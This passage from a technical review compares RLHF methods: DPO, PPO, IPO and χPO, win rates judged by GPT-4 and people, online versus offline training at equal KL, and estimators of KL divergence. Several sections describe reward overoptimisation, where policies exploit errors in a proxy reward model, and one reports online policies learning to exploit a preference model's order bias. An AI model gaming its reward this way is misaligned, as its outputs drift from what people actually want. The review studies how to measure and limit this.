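| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
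| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 ranked DPO behind PPO with the simple prompt and ahead of it with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues explain that, under the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They used the concise prompt for their main TL;DR results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. That was a sensible choice, but the 61% and 57% win rates depend on it.

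The human judgments of DPO against PPO also cover only 150 pairs of summaries, most of which two people rated. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the human figure of 58% is barely distinguishable from a tie. If GPT-4 judged about the same number of pairs, its figures of 47% and 54% are not distinguishable from a tie.

With the concise prompt, GPT-4's overall win rate for DPO was closer to the human one, but GPT-4 agreed with people on slightly fewer individual judgments (67% against 70%). This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel in a win rate. A more worrying result is that GPT-4 underrated the supervised model. People preferred that model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 27% or 32% of the time, depending on the prompt. This gap of at least 11 points is far bigger than DPO's four-point lead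 over PPO on TL;DR.

The last column compares the same PPO model at two sampling temperatures. People preferred its summaries at T = 1 to those at T = 0 only 17% of the time. The temperature made a much bigger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO.

### PPO with a better implementation

Xu and colleagues set out to explain why DPO did better than PPO on academic benchmarks when, by their account, the most successful assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. They suspected that researchers were running PPO badly and identified three additions that improved its results.

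The first is advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size so that the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. The second is a larger batch, which makes each update less noisy than with the baseline's 64 samples. The third is an update to the reference policy after each training step. The program moves the reference policy's weights slightly towards those of the current policy, making it an exponential moving average of the policies so far.

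A moving reference policy changes the problem PPO is solving. Suppose PPO finds the exact optimum π₁, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and then uses π₁ as the new reference policy. The next optimum is proportional to π₁ exp(r/β), and therefore to π_ref exp(2r/β). After k rounds, the policy is the optimum for the original reference policy with a coefficient of β/k. A moving average does this gradually, so the policy can keep moving away from the supervised model while the measured penalty remains small. This may well produce better responses, but it would count as excess divergence in a benchmark that scores the result with the original π_ref and β.

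For HH, the team trained Llama 2 7B with each method. They scored its responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training, and also had GPT-4 compare the responses with the dataset's preferred ones. In the table, iterative DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the current model, labels them with a reward model and trains on them.

| Method on HH | Score from separate reward model | Wins / ties / losses against the preferred response (%) |
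|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 / 18 / 27 |
| PPO without the additions | 0.706 | – |
| PPO with all three | 0.718 | 57 / 21 / 22 |

In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%.

The three additions can't explain PPO's lead on HH. PPO without them already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611, and together they added only 0.012. They made a much bigger difference on programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter supervised model solved 38.6% of the easiest problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts. PPO without the additions lowered this to 18.0%, and PPO with all three raised it to 44.4%. A researcher who had run only the version without the additions would have concluded that PPO makes the model worse.

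Some other difference must therefore account for PPO's success on HH, perhaps the starting model or the match between that model and the preference data. On a separate safety dataset, Xu and colleagues found that DPO was very sensitive to this match. When DPO started from a general instruction-following model, 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the general model. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own responses, reached 99.9%, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's.

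Xu and colleagues did not repeat the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, though their study is often read as overturning the earlier result. Rafailov and colleagues had compared PPO with DPO on film reviews, Reddit posts and news articles, while Xu and colleagues used HH, the safety dataset and two sets of programming problems. The later results refute the general claim that DPO matches or beats PPO, but they don't show whether a better PPO run would have beaten DPO on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues also report HH scores without KL divergences, so PPO's higher reward may have required moving further from the reference policy.

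Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each algorithm on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. They then averaged the scores over 11 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. PPO led by 0.7 points on average. On HH, PPO scored 57.9 and DPO scored 57.8.

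Larger differences in individual categories partly cancel in the average. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Data mattered more than the algorithm. DPO scored 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by a language model, which was 3.2 points more than when trained on HH. Like win rates, these benchmarks don't measure how well an algorithm optimises the RLHF objective.

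### When DPO and the RLHF objective share an optimum

Better tuning can lead PPO and DPO to the same result only if they have the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues showed that they do by deriving DPO from the RLHF objective. But the derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and, in effect, that the comparisons cover every response that matters.

Xu and colleagues give a simple example of how DPO can fail when the preference data doesn't cover every response. A prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so it reaches its minimum whenever y₂ has probability zero. A policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time therefore minimises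 the loss. PPO could never produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for giving a response that the reference policy never gives.

From this they conclude that every solution PPO can find is also a solution for DPO, but not the reverse. The second half depends on a response having zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability, however small, so any DPO policy is the exact optimum for the reward it implies. That reward fits the comparisons as well as any other, so a reward model could in principle have learned it and led PPO to the same policy.

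The example still shows what each algorithm can detect. If the reference probability of y₃ is raised to 0.001, with the difference taken equally from the other two responses, the policy with 90% on y₃ has a KL divergence of about 6 nats, while a policy that always gives y₁ has 0.69. DPO's loss is the same for both because it has no term for y₃. PPO would sample y₃, score it and apply the KL penalty. In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

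In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proposed a different condition, which concerns the quality of the reference policy. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the formula for π* gives

log(π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

If the reference policy gives the rejected response much more often than the preferred one, the right-hand side can be negative. When it is, the best policy for the RLHF objective also gives the rejected response more often, because the KL penalty for correcting this would exceed the gain in reward. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this happens for no pair in the dataset.

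For their counterexample, they start from π* and a pair for which the right-hand side is negative. They multiply the probability of y_w by exp(ε) and that of y_l by exp(−ε), for some small positive ε, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. DPO's loss on the pair falls from −log σ(Δr) to −log σ(Δr + 2βε), where Δr is the difference in reward. Since the new policy has a lower loss, π* can't minimise DPO's loss.

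The trouble with this argument is that it never uses the negative sign. The same change lowers the loss on any pair, including pairs that meet the condition, so it would show that DPO and RLHF never agree. What drives the result is the assumption that every label favours y_w. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only a share p = σ(Δr) of labels do, and the rest favour y_l. Let z be the difference between DPO's implied rewards for the two responses. The average loss on the pair is then

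−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

Its derivative is σ(z) − p, which is zero when z = Δr. This is the difference that π* implies, whether or not π* gives the better response the higher probability.

For example, consider two responses, where the better one has a reward of 1, the worse one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The table shows how often each policy gives the better response.

| Reference policy | Condition met? | Optimum of the RLHF objective | DPO with Bradley-Terry labels | DPO if every label favours the better response |
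|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 28% | 28% | Approaches 100% |
| 50% | Yes | 88% | 88% | Approaches 100% |

The two objectives have the same optimum when the labels include the expected share of disagreement, but not when the labels are unanimous. This holds in both rows, so the condition on the reference policy makes no difference. Unanimous labels are common in practice because most datasets have only one label per pair, and the classifier in the film-review experiment always labelled a given pair the same way. DPO's loss on such a pair, taken alone, puts no limit on the implied reward difference, so only early stopping and the influence of similar pairs keep it from growing. But a separate reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, so this doesn't by itself favour PPO.

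The condition does identify the pairs on which the RLHF objective itself favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues found that this happens on 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a β of 0.1. That figure depends heavily on the scale of the reward. The average reward difference in their data was about 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry annotators would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. If the labels were more consistent than that, the true differences are larger and the condition fails less often. The reference policy's log ratios, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 47 nats. Differences in length can produce much of this spread, since each extra token lowers a response's probability.

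As a remedy, the team adds a margin to DPO's loss that pushes the policy harder towards the preferred response, especially when the reference policy gives both responses a low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.1% to 26.6%. When the team deliberately worsened the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data, the new method scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. The margin may be useful when the reference policy is poor. But it works by moving the policy's target away from π*, so even a perfectly trained policy would have an optimality gap on the original RLHF objective.

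## Online and offline training compared at equal KL

PPO and DPO differ in where their training responses come from, but also in their loss functions, whether they use a separate reward model and how much tuning they need. When one beats the other, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the cause is therefore hard to isolate. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) isolated the effect of the response source as far as they could. They applied the same loss function to fresh responses (online) and to a fixed dataset (offline), and found that online training did better when they compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy.

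Online methods usually outperform offline ones in reinforcement learning because they observe the true reward of whatever they try. That reason doesn't apply to RLHF, where an online method learns its reward from the same labelled pairs that an offline method trains on. The online method has no extra information about what people want, so any advantage has to come from making better use of the pairs.

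### The same loss on different responses

Both arms of the experiment used IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation), a relative of DPO. Let ρ be the quantity that DPO multiplies by β inside its loss:

ρ = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

IPO minimises (βρ − ½)², which is smallest at ρ = 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, training pushes ρ towards 5 nats, and with β at 1 towards 0.5. IPO therefore has a stopping point, which DPO lacks on pairs with unanimous labels. (The paper's main text prints the target for ρ as β/2. This must be a slip, because a larger β would then weaken the constraint. Its appendix has the form given here.)

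The team followed Gao and colleagues' 2022 design. They used four public datasets: TL;DR, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH, and users' votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter golden preference model on the original human labels and used it to relabel every pair. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. At each later step, the current policy generated two responses to each prompt in a batch, the proxy chose the better one, and the policy was updated with the IPO loss.

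A preference model reads both responses together, so their order can affect its choice. The team randomised the order in training, but some bias remained and the online policies learned to exploit it. The team therefore ran every comparison in both orders and used the difference.

The golden model also judged the results. Each policy's score was its win rate over 2,048 prompts against a fixed opponent, which the team had trained online against the golden model. That opponent had better information than either arm, so a win rate near 50% would be an excellent result. With 2,048 prompts, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. The KL estimates came from only 256 prompts and are also subject to error.

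With both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Online policies generally had a higher win rate than offline policies at the same KL, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger on TL;DR and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

### Was the comparison fair?

Online training used a single setting of 4,000 steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.1. For offline training, the team tried three learning rates, three values of β and runs of either 4,000 or 20,000 steps, and plotted all the checkpoints together. This gave offline training many more chances to produce a good policy, and the best of many noisy checkpoints also tends to look better than it is. Online training led despite this disadvantage, which makes the finding stronger. The disadvantage was smaller on TL;DR, because the online setting came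 partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on summarisation. Nobody had tuned it on the other three datasets.

The labels also favoured the offline arm. It trained on the judge's own choices, while the online arm relied on the proxy's imperfect imitation of the judge. But the online arm could use an unlimited number of labels.

All prompts, including those used for evaluation, came from the training split. The experiment therefore shows how well each method optimises on prompts used in training, and the gap between the methods could be larger or smaller on new Reddit posts. An offline run of 20,000 steps processes 640,000 pairs, several times the number in TL;DR, so the model may have memorised some of the data. Equal KL also does not mean equal compute, because online training has to generate responses and run a second model. The team did not try to equalise compute.

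The warning of Gao and colleagues against comparing algorithms by KL applies less strongly here. Using one loss, one network and one starting point removes many of the differences that separated PPO from best-of-n in their experiment. It does not remove them all, because IPO's optimum depends on where the responses come from. If they come from a fixed distribution μ, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β)

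where p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Offline, μ is the dataset. Online, μ is the current policy, so the target moves as the policy improves. The two arms share a formula but pursue somewhat different targets, and an online and an offline policy at 10 nats need not be equally close to overoptimisation.

### One budget or the whole curve

As with PPO and best-of-n, the winner at equal KL can depend on the budget. Which budget is the right one depends in turn on β. Suppose two methods have been run to 2 and to 10 nats, with these rewards:

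| Method | Reward at 2 nats | Reward at 10 nats | Best objective at β = 0.2 | Best objective at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Comparing the methods at 2 nats would favour A, and comparing them at 10 nats would favour B, and each result would be right for some users. On a plot of reward against KL, all points with the same objective lie on a straight line with slope β, and the best checkpoint is the one that touches the highest such line. A larger β makes these lines steeper and favours checkpoints at lower KL. A comparison at a single KL budget therefore shows which method is better only for some values of β. If one method's curve is higher at every KL, that method is better for every β and can fairly be said to have a better frontier.

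The choice of KL budget mattered little for the IPO runs because the online curve was generally higher. The result did depend on the budget when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair. With this loss, the online and offline curves on Chatbot Arena were almost the same, but offline was slightly ahead at high KL, so a comparison at a single low budget would have shown a tie.

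At a single matched KL value, one method may also already be past its peak. Curves that include both peaks show this, and they show whether a lead holds over a range of checkpoints or depends on one lucky run.

### Why offline training fell behind

One possible explanation is data coverage, since an online run sees responses from a series of improving policies, whereas the offline dataset is fixed. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run generated, along with its label. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines, although losing one or two batches was enough to make the runs diverge sharply. The team then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. Even with the same coverage as the online run, the resulting policies did little better than those trained on the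 original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result.

Heavy shuffling hurt performance, but light shuffling did not. So it seems to help if the policy trains on responses like those it would currently write, although they need not be exactly current. Coverage also matters somewhat, since training on shuffled data matched online training with the imitation loss and closed much of the gap on two of three datasets with larger IPO policies. This is of little practical help to developers, who would have to complete an online run to obtain the data.

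The team also tested whether the original responses were too poor. They had the final online policy write both responses to each prompt and the golden model label them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the reference policy.

This result is surprising because, in theory, offline training should have recovered the strong policy that generated the data. If the online run had converged, its final policy μ would satisfy the formula for IPO's optimum with μ on both sides. The offline optimum for data from μ would then be μ itself, apart from any difference between the proxy's labels and the golden model's. Tang and colleagues suggest that offline training failed because the theory assumes that μ covers every possible response. A real policy concentrates on a small set of responses, and here they were far from what the reference policy would generate. Training can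 minimise the loss on such pairs without making the policy more likely to generate those responses.

Other combinations of responses support the same conclusion. Pairing responses from an early online policy with those from a late one gave a clear contrast in quality but did not help. Pairing the early policy's responses with the reference policy's worked better, though it was unclear whether this beat the original dataset. The most important factor was that at least one response in each pair was typical of the policy at the start of training.

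A third possibility is that offline policies are worse at telling better responses from worse ones. DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier, using the sign of ρ to predict which response people prefer. Offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy on the dataset, compared with 70–90% for the proxy preference models. But accuracy did not explain the win rates. Online policies classified the same pairs correctly less than half the time and still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. In their 2024 study of overoptimisation in offline methods, Rafailov and colleagues found the same on TL;DR with DPO and SLiC, and with IPO once they compared policies of equal size. A low training loss did not predict a high win rate either. Neither classification accuracy nor training loss can replace sampling from the policy and scoring its responses.

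Offline training also made the preferred responses in the dataset less likely, and the rejected ones less likely still. Rafailov and colleagues explain why some decline is normal. If the preferred responses are typical of the reference policy, then the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away from the reference. Their win rates first rose and then fell as this divergence grew. The danger is that the lost probability goes to bad responses outside the dataset, as in Xu and colleagues' example with three responses.

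The most telling test of optimisation was whether policies could classify pairs of their own samples. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO's exact optimum gives the better of any two responses the larger increase over its reference probability, so it should classify every pair correctly. None of the trained policies, online or offline, did significantly better than chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that all of them were probably far from optimal. The test doesn't measure how far, and two samples from one policy are often close in quality, so small errors in ρ can reverse the classification. Even so, chance-level accuracy suggests that both frontiers fell well short of the ideal, although the online one was better.

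### A value of β does not fix the KL

An experimenter who wants policies at several levels of KL normally varies β. With offline methods this gives poor control, for reasons set out by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. Their framework, GPO, treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as cases of one loss f(βρ) with different functions f. For small ρ, the average loss is approximately

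f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²]

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term pushes the policy towards the preferred responses. The third term penalises the square of ρ and so holds the policy near the reference. If the pairs come from the current policy, a small step that reduces this penalty also reduces the KL divergence, because the two have the same gradient up to a constant. This no longer holds when the pairs come from a dataset, where the penalty covers only the dataset's responses.

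The GPO paper tracks the squared penalty and the KL during training on TL;DR. When β was large, they rose together, the penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. When β was small, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL poorly. Experimenters need a small β to reach the high-KL end of the curve, so they have the least control over the KL where overoptimisation is most likely.

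The same β also constrains the policy by different amounts in different losses. Minimising the approximation above gives ρ = −f′(0)/(f″(0)β). This is 2/β for DPO and 1/β for IPO, which the GPO paper writes as (βρ − 1)², so near the start of training DPO is constrained half as strongly as IPO at equal β. The difference grows as ρ moves further from zero, because IPO pulls ρ back once it passes the target and DPO doesn't. In an experiment with an 11-billion-parameter golden model, IPO's best win rate came at a β of around 1, while DPO and most other losses did best at around 10. But when Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against measured KL, all the losses had similar curves, with similar peaks at similar KL. Comparing them at equal β would have ranked some losses above others even though they performed about equally well. The scale of β for IPO also differs between papers, as a value of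 1 in the GPO paper equals 0.5 in the online-offline study, where the target is ½ instead of 1.

Rafailov and colleagues treated each of their seven β values as a KL budget, but they also measured the KL of their Pythia policies after one pass through 92,000 TL;DR pairs and at four intermediate checkpoints. The same β led to quite different KL. Policies with 1 billion parameters moved much further from their reference than larger ones did, and IPO generally stayed closer than DPO or SLiC. They plotted win rates against measured KL, which avoids confusing these effects with differences in quality. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the shape of a curve is more reliable than the order of two neighbouring points.

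The team also measured how much of the variation in DPO's implied reward could be predicted from response length alone. The share was higher in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets, which suggests that a policy kept closer to the reference model relies more on simple features such as length. Wins at low KL may therefore depend more on length than wins at high KL. Adding an explicit length penalty changed the curve of win rate against KL, but win rate still fell at high KL, and at small budgets the penalised policies did worse than ordinary DPO.

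### Workable budgets differ between models

If models of every size peaked at about the same KL, a researcher could find the right KL budget on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. Some experiments support this. Gao and colleagues saw peaks at nearly equal KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues saw the same for 770 million and 3 billion. Tang's team warned that the figures are not strictly comparable, because KL is measured from a different reference policy at each size.

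Other results on TL;DR are less encouraging. In the offline runs of Rafailov and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter policies began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter policies trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also found differences between model sizes in online training. They trained Pythia models with RLOO, a method similar to PPO but without a value function, following the recipe of the 2024 reproduction. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output regardless of how far the policy moves from its starting point. In these runs, KL could grow steadily without an immediate collapse at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar levels of KL came with severe overoptimisation at 2.8 billion. With an ordinary KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter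 model trained stably and stayed close to its starting policy.

Oddly, the middle size was the fragile one. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with a single random seed and acknowledge that chance could partly explain this.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Gao's team and Tang's both kept the proxy fixed while they changed the size of the policy. In offline training the policy implies its own reward, so changing the policy's size also changes the proxy. Çağatan and Akgün followed a recipe that likewise trains a separate reward model at each size. Perhaps the workable KL budget depends mainly on the quality of the proxy and only appears to depend on the size of the policy. No one has tested this directly on TL;DR. Until someone does, an experimenter who changes the model should measure the curve again instead of reusing the old budget.

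The choice between online and offline training still matters for larger policies. Tang and colleagues trained policies of up to 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gap between the best online and offline results narrowed slowly as the policies grew, and the team could not tell whether it would close.

### Reweighting the offline data

If offline training suffers because its responses no longer resemble the policy's own, one remedy is to give more weight to those that still do. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply DPO's loss on each pair by

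w = [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

If training has cut each response's probability to a tenth of its original value, the pair counts for a hundredth as much. With unlimited data from the reference policy, the weighted loss would on average equal the online DPO loss. Some ratios are very large, so the method caps the weight to stop a few pairs from dominating the loss.

In tests on TL;DR with Llama-3.2-3B and labels from a golden reward model, ordinary DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the training data at a β of 0.01, then deteriorated as KL increased. The weighted version settled at a KL of about 30 nats and did not deteriorate. At a β of 0.1, it moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and won more comparisons.

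The method probably does not work by imitating online training. Importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, which at 30 nats is more than ten trillion, far more than the dataset contains. Nguyen and colleagues themselves offer a more plausible explanation. As the policy moves away, the dataset's responses become less likely, so their weights shrink and the updates fade out, which acts as automatic early stopping. Unlike an online run, however, the method provides no labels for the new responses the policy has started to write.

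On HH, GPT-4 judged the weighted policy's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO, averaged over three seeds. Both methods used a β of 0.05, but their KL was not matched. In the TL;DR runs, weighting raised KL at some values of β and lowered it at others, so part of the three-point lead on HH could come from a difference in KL.

### Is KL the wrong constraint?

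Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a constraint for offline training. They ask whether offline methods overoptimise because the dataset lacks information or because the algorithms use the data badly, and conclude that better algorithms can help. The online-offline experiment fits this view, since online training produced better policies from the same labels.

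Their argument turns on how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Suppose it learned from responses written by the reference policy, and let e(y) be its error on response y. The average size of the error under the new policy is the average of (π/π_ref)|e| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| ≤ √(C × E_ref[e²]), where C = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

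C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It equals 1 when the policies are identical, and it is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them, up to a constant shift and scale. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small when the ratio itself is huge.

Two policies at equal KL can therefore differ greatly in coverage:

| Change from the reference policy | KL (nats) | C | Factor by which typical error may grow |
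|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely responses rises from 50% to 70% | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A one-in-a-million response rises to 1% | 0.08 | 101 | 10 |

The reward model was trained on many examples of the common response and probably none of the rare one. The two policies have the same KL divergence but very different χ² divergences, and the policy that favours the rare response is the one likely to be exploiting an error in the reward model.

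The resulting algorithm, χPO, is a small change to DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips extreme values. The added ratio penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, whereas the limit under χPO's penalty is on the order of 11.

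Huang and colleagues prove that, for n labelled pairs and a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy the network could represent, which may be very poorly covered. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs drawn from the reference policy and a network able to represent the optimum. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on unobservable quantities. The result gives strong reason to expect χPO to resist overoptimisation, but it doesn't predict how much χPO will gain on TL;DR.

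If the theory is right about offline training, equal KL is a questionable basis for judging which offline policy is safer to optimise further. χPO aims at a different optimum from that of the RLHF objective, so a benchmark that scored it only by that objective would penalise it for the caution it was designed to provide.

Experiments by others give χPO mixed support. In Nguyen and colleagues' TL;DR runs, it was the only earlier method to avoid overoptimisation at a β of 0.01. But on HH, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's 67.2% of the time, a lower rate than DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the χ² results. They also could not get DPO working as a baseline on HH with the original DPO code or with TRL. DPO did no better there than the supervised model, and its results varied widely from run to run.

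## How the KL figure is measured and how it goes wrong

Comparisons at equal KL rely on estimates, because a trained policy's exact KL divergence is an average over every response it could give, and there are too many to list. Best-of-n has a formula for an upper bound on its divergence, but a policy trained with PPO or DPO has no such formula. Its position on the horizontal axis of a reward-KL plot is estimated from a sample of its responses.

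### Estimates from sampled responses

For a response y sampled from the policy π, let ℓ = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The plain Monte Carlo estimator of the KL divergence is the average of ℓ over a sample of such responses. It is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, but it can be noisy. The estimate can even be negative, which a KL divergence never is, because ℓ is negative for any response that training has made less likely.

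Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many RLHF programmers have followed, compared this estimator with two alternatives:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ½ ℓ²

k3 = ℓ + (e^(−ℓ) − 1)

k2 and k3 are never negative. k2 is biased, though only slightly when the two policies are close. k3 is unbiased because e^(−ℓ) is the ratio π_ref/π, whose average over the policy's own responses is one, so the term in brackets averages zero. That term is high when ℓ is low, so it cancels some of the noise in ℓ.

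Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 but only 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, k2 and k3 had almost no advantage (1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1), and k2 was 25% too high on average.

Policies on TL;DR often end up more than 10 nats from the reference. If Schulman's normal distributions are moved 10 nats apart, k1 has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, which averaging over a few hundred prompts reduces to a tolerable level. k2 averages 60 nats instead of 10. k3 is unbiased in theory, but its standard deviation is about 22,000 nats because a few rare responses have an enormous ratio π_ref/π. In this example, k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the KL is below about 0.6 nats.

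Coste and colleagues used k2 for PPO and reported a KL as high as 150. The bias in k2 could explain why the figure is so high. If they squared the log ratio of whole responses, and if the log ratios were roughly normal, the true divergence was nearer 16 nats.

RLHF programs usually avoid the worst of this by applying an estimator to each token and adding up the results. The divergence at a single token is typically a fraction of a nat, and k3 works well for values that small.

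All these estimates require responses sampled from the policy being measured. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any other source. This matters most for offline methods such as DPO, where evaluators may be tempted to reuse the dataset's responses instead of generating new ones.

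### Summing over the vocabulary

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed an estimator that uses more of the information a language model produces. To choose a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Plain Monte Carlo uses only the probability of the token that the model happened to choose. The new estimator instead computes the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position t, and adds these up along the sampled response:

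Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) log[π(v | x, y_<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_<t)]

Here v runs over the vocabulary and y_<t is the part of the response before position t. This kind of step, called Rao-Blackwellisation, replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The estimate is unbiased and never negative.

Suppose each response in the example with A, B and C is a single token, and the policy is the optimum for β = 1, whose KL from the reference is 0.32 nats. The table compares the estimators' values after one sample.

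| Estimator | If A is drawn (18%) | If B is drawn (29%) | If C is drawn (53%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (plain Monte Carlo) | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| k2 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| k3 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is exact for one-token responses, but for longer ones it still varies with the sampled response, because the divergence at later positions depends on the earlier tokens.

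Amini and colleagues claimed to prove that their estimator never has a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, gives a counterexample. The policy writes "ax" or "bx", each half the time. The reference policy writes "ax" a quarter of the time, "bx" a quarter and "bz" half. The policy writes "ax" and "bx" each twice as often as the reference does, so ℓ is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for both, and plain Monte Carlo always gives the exact KL. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.14 after "ax" and 1.24 after "bx", which is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 0.55.

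This happens because the errors at the two positions cancel in the plain estimate. Starting with "b" lowers ℓ at the first token and raises it by the same amount at the second. The new estimator averages away the variation at the first token, so nothing offsets the variation at the second.

### How much the better estimator helps

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive reviews, then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the average KL over the prompts was 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellised version. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations fell to 0.05 and 0.03. The k3 estimator, applied to whole responses, did much worse, with a standard deviation of 2.54 and an average of 6.28, which is too low. Amini and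 colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing a few rare responses with very large ratios would have the same effect.

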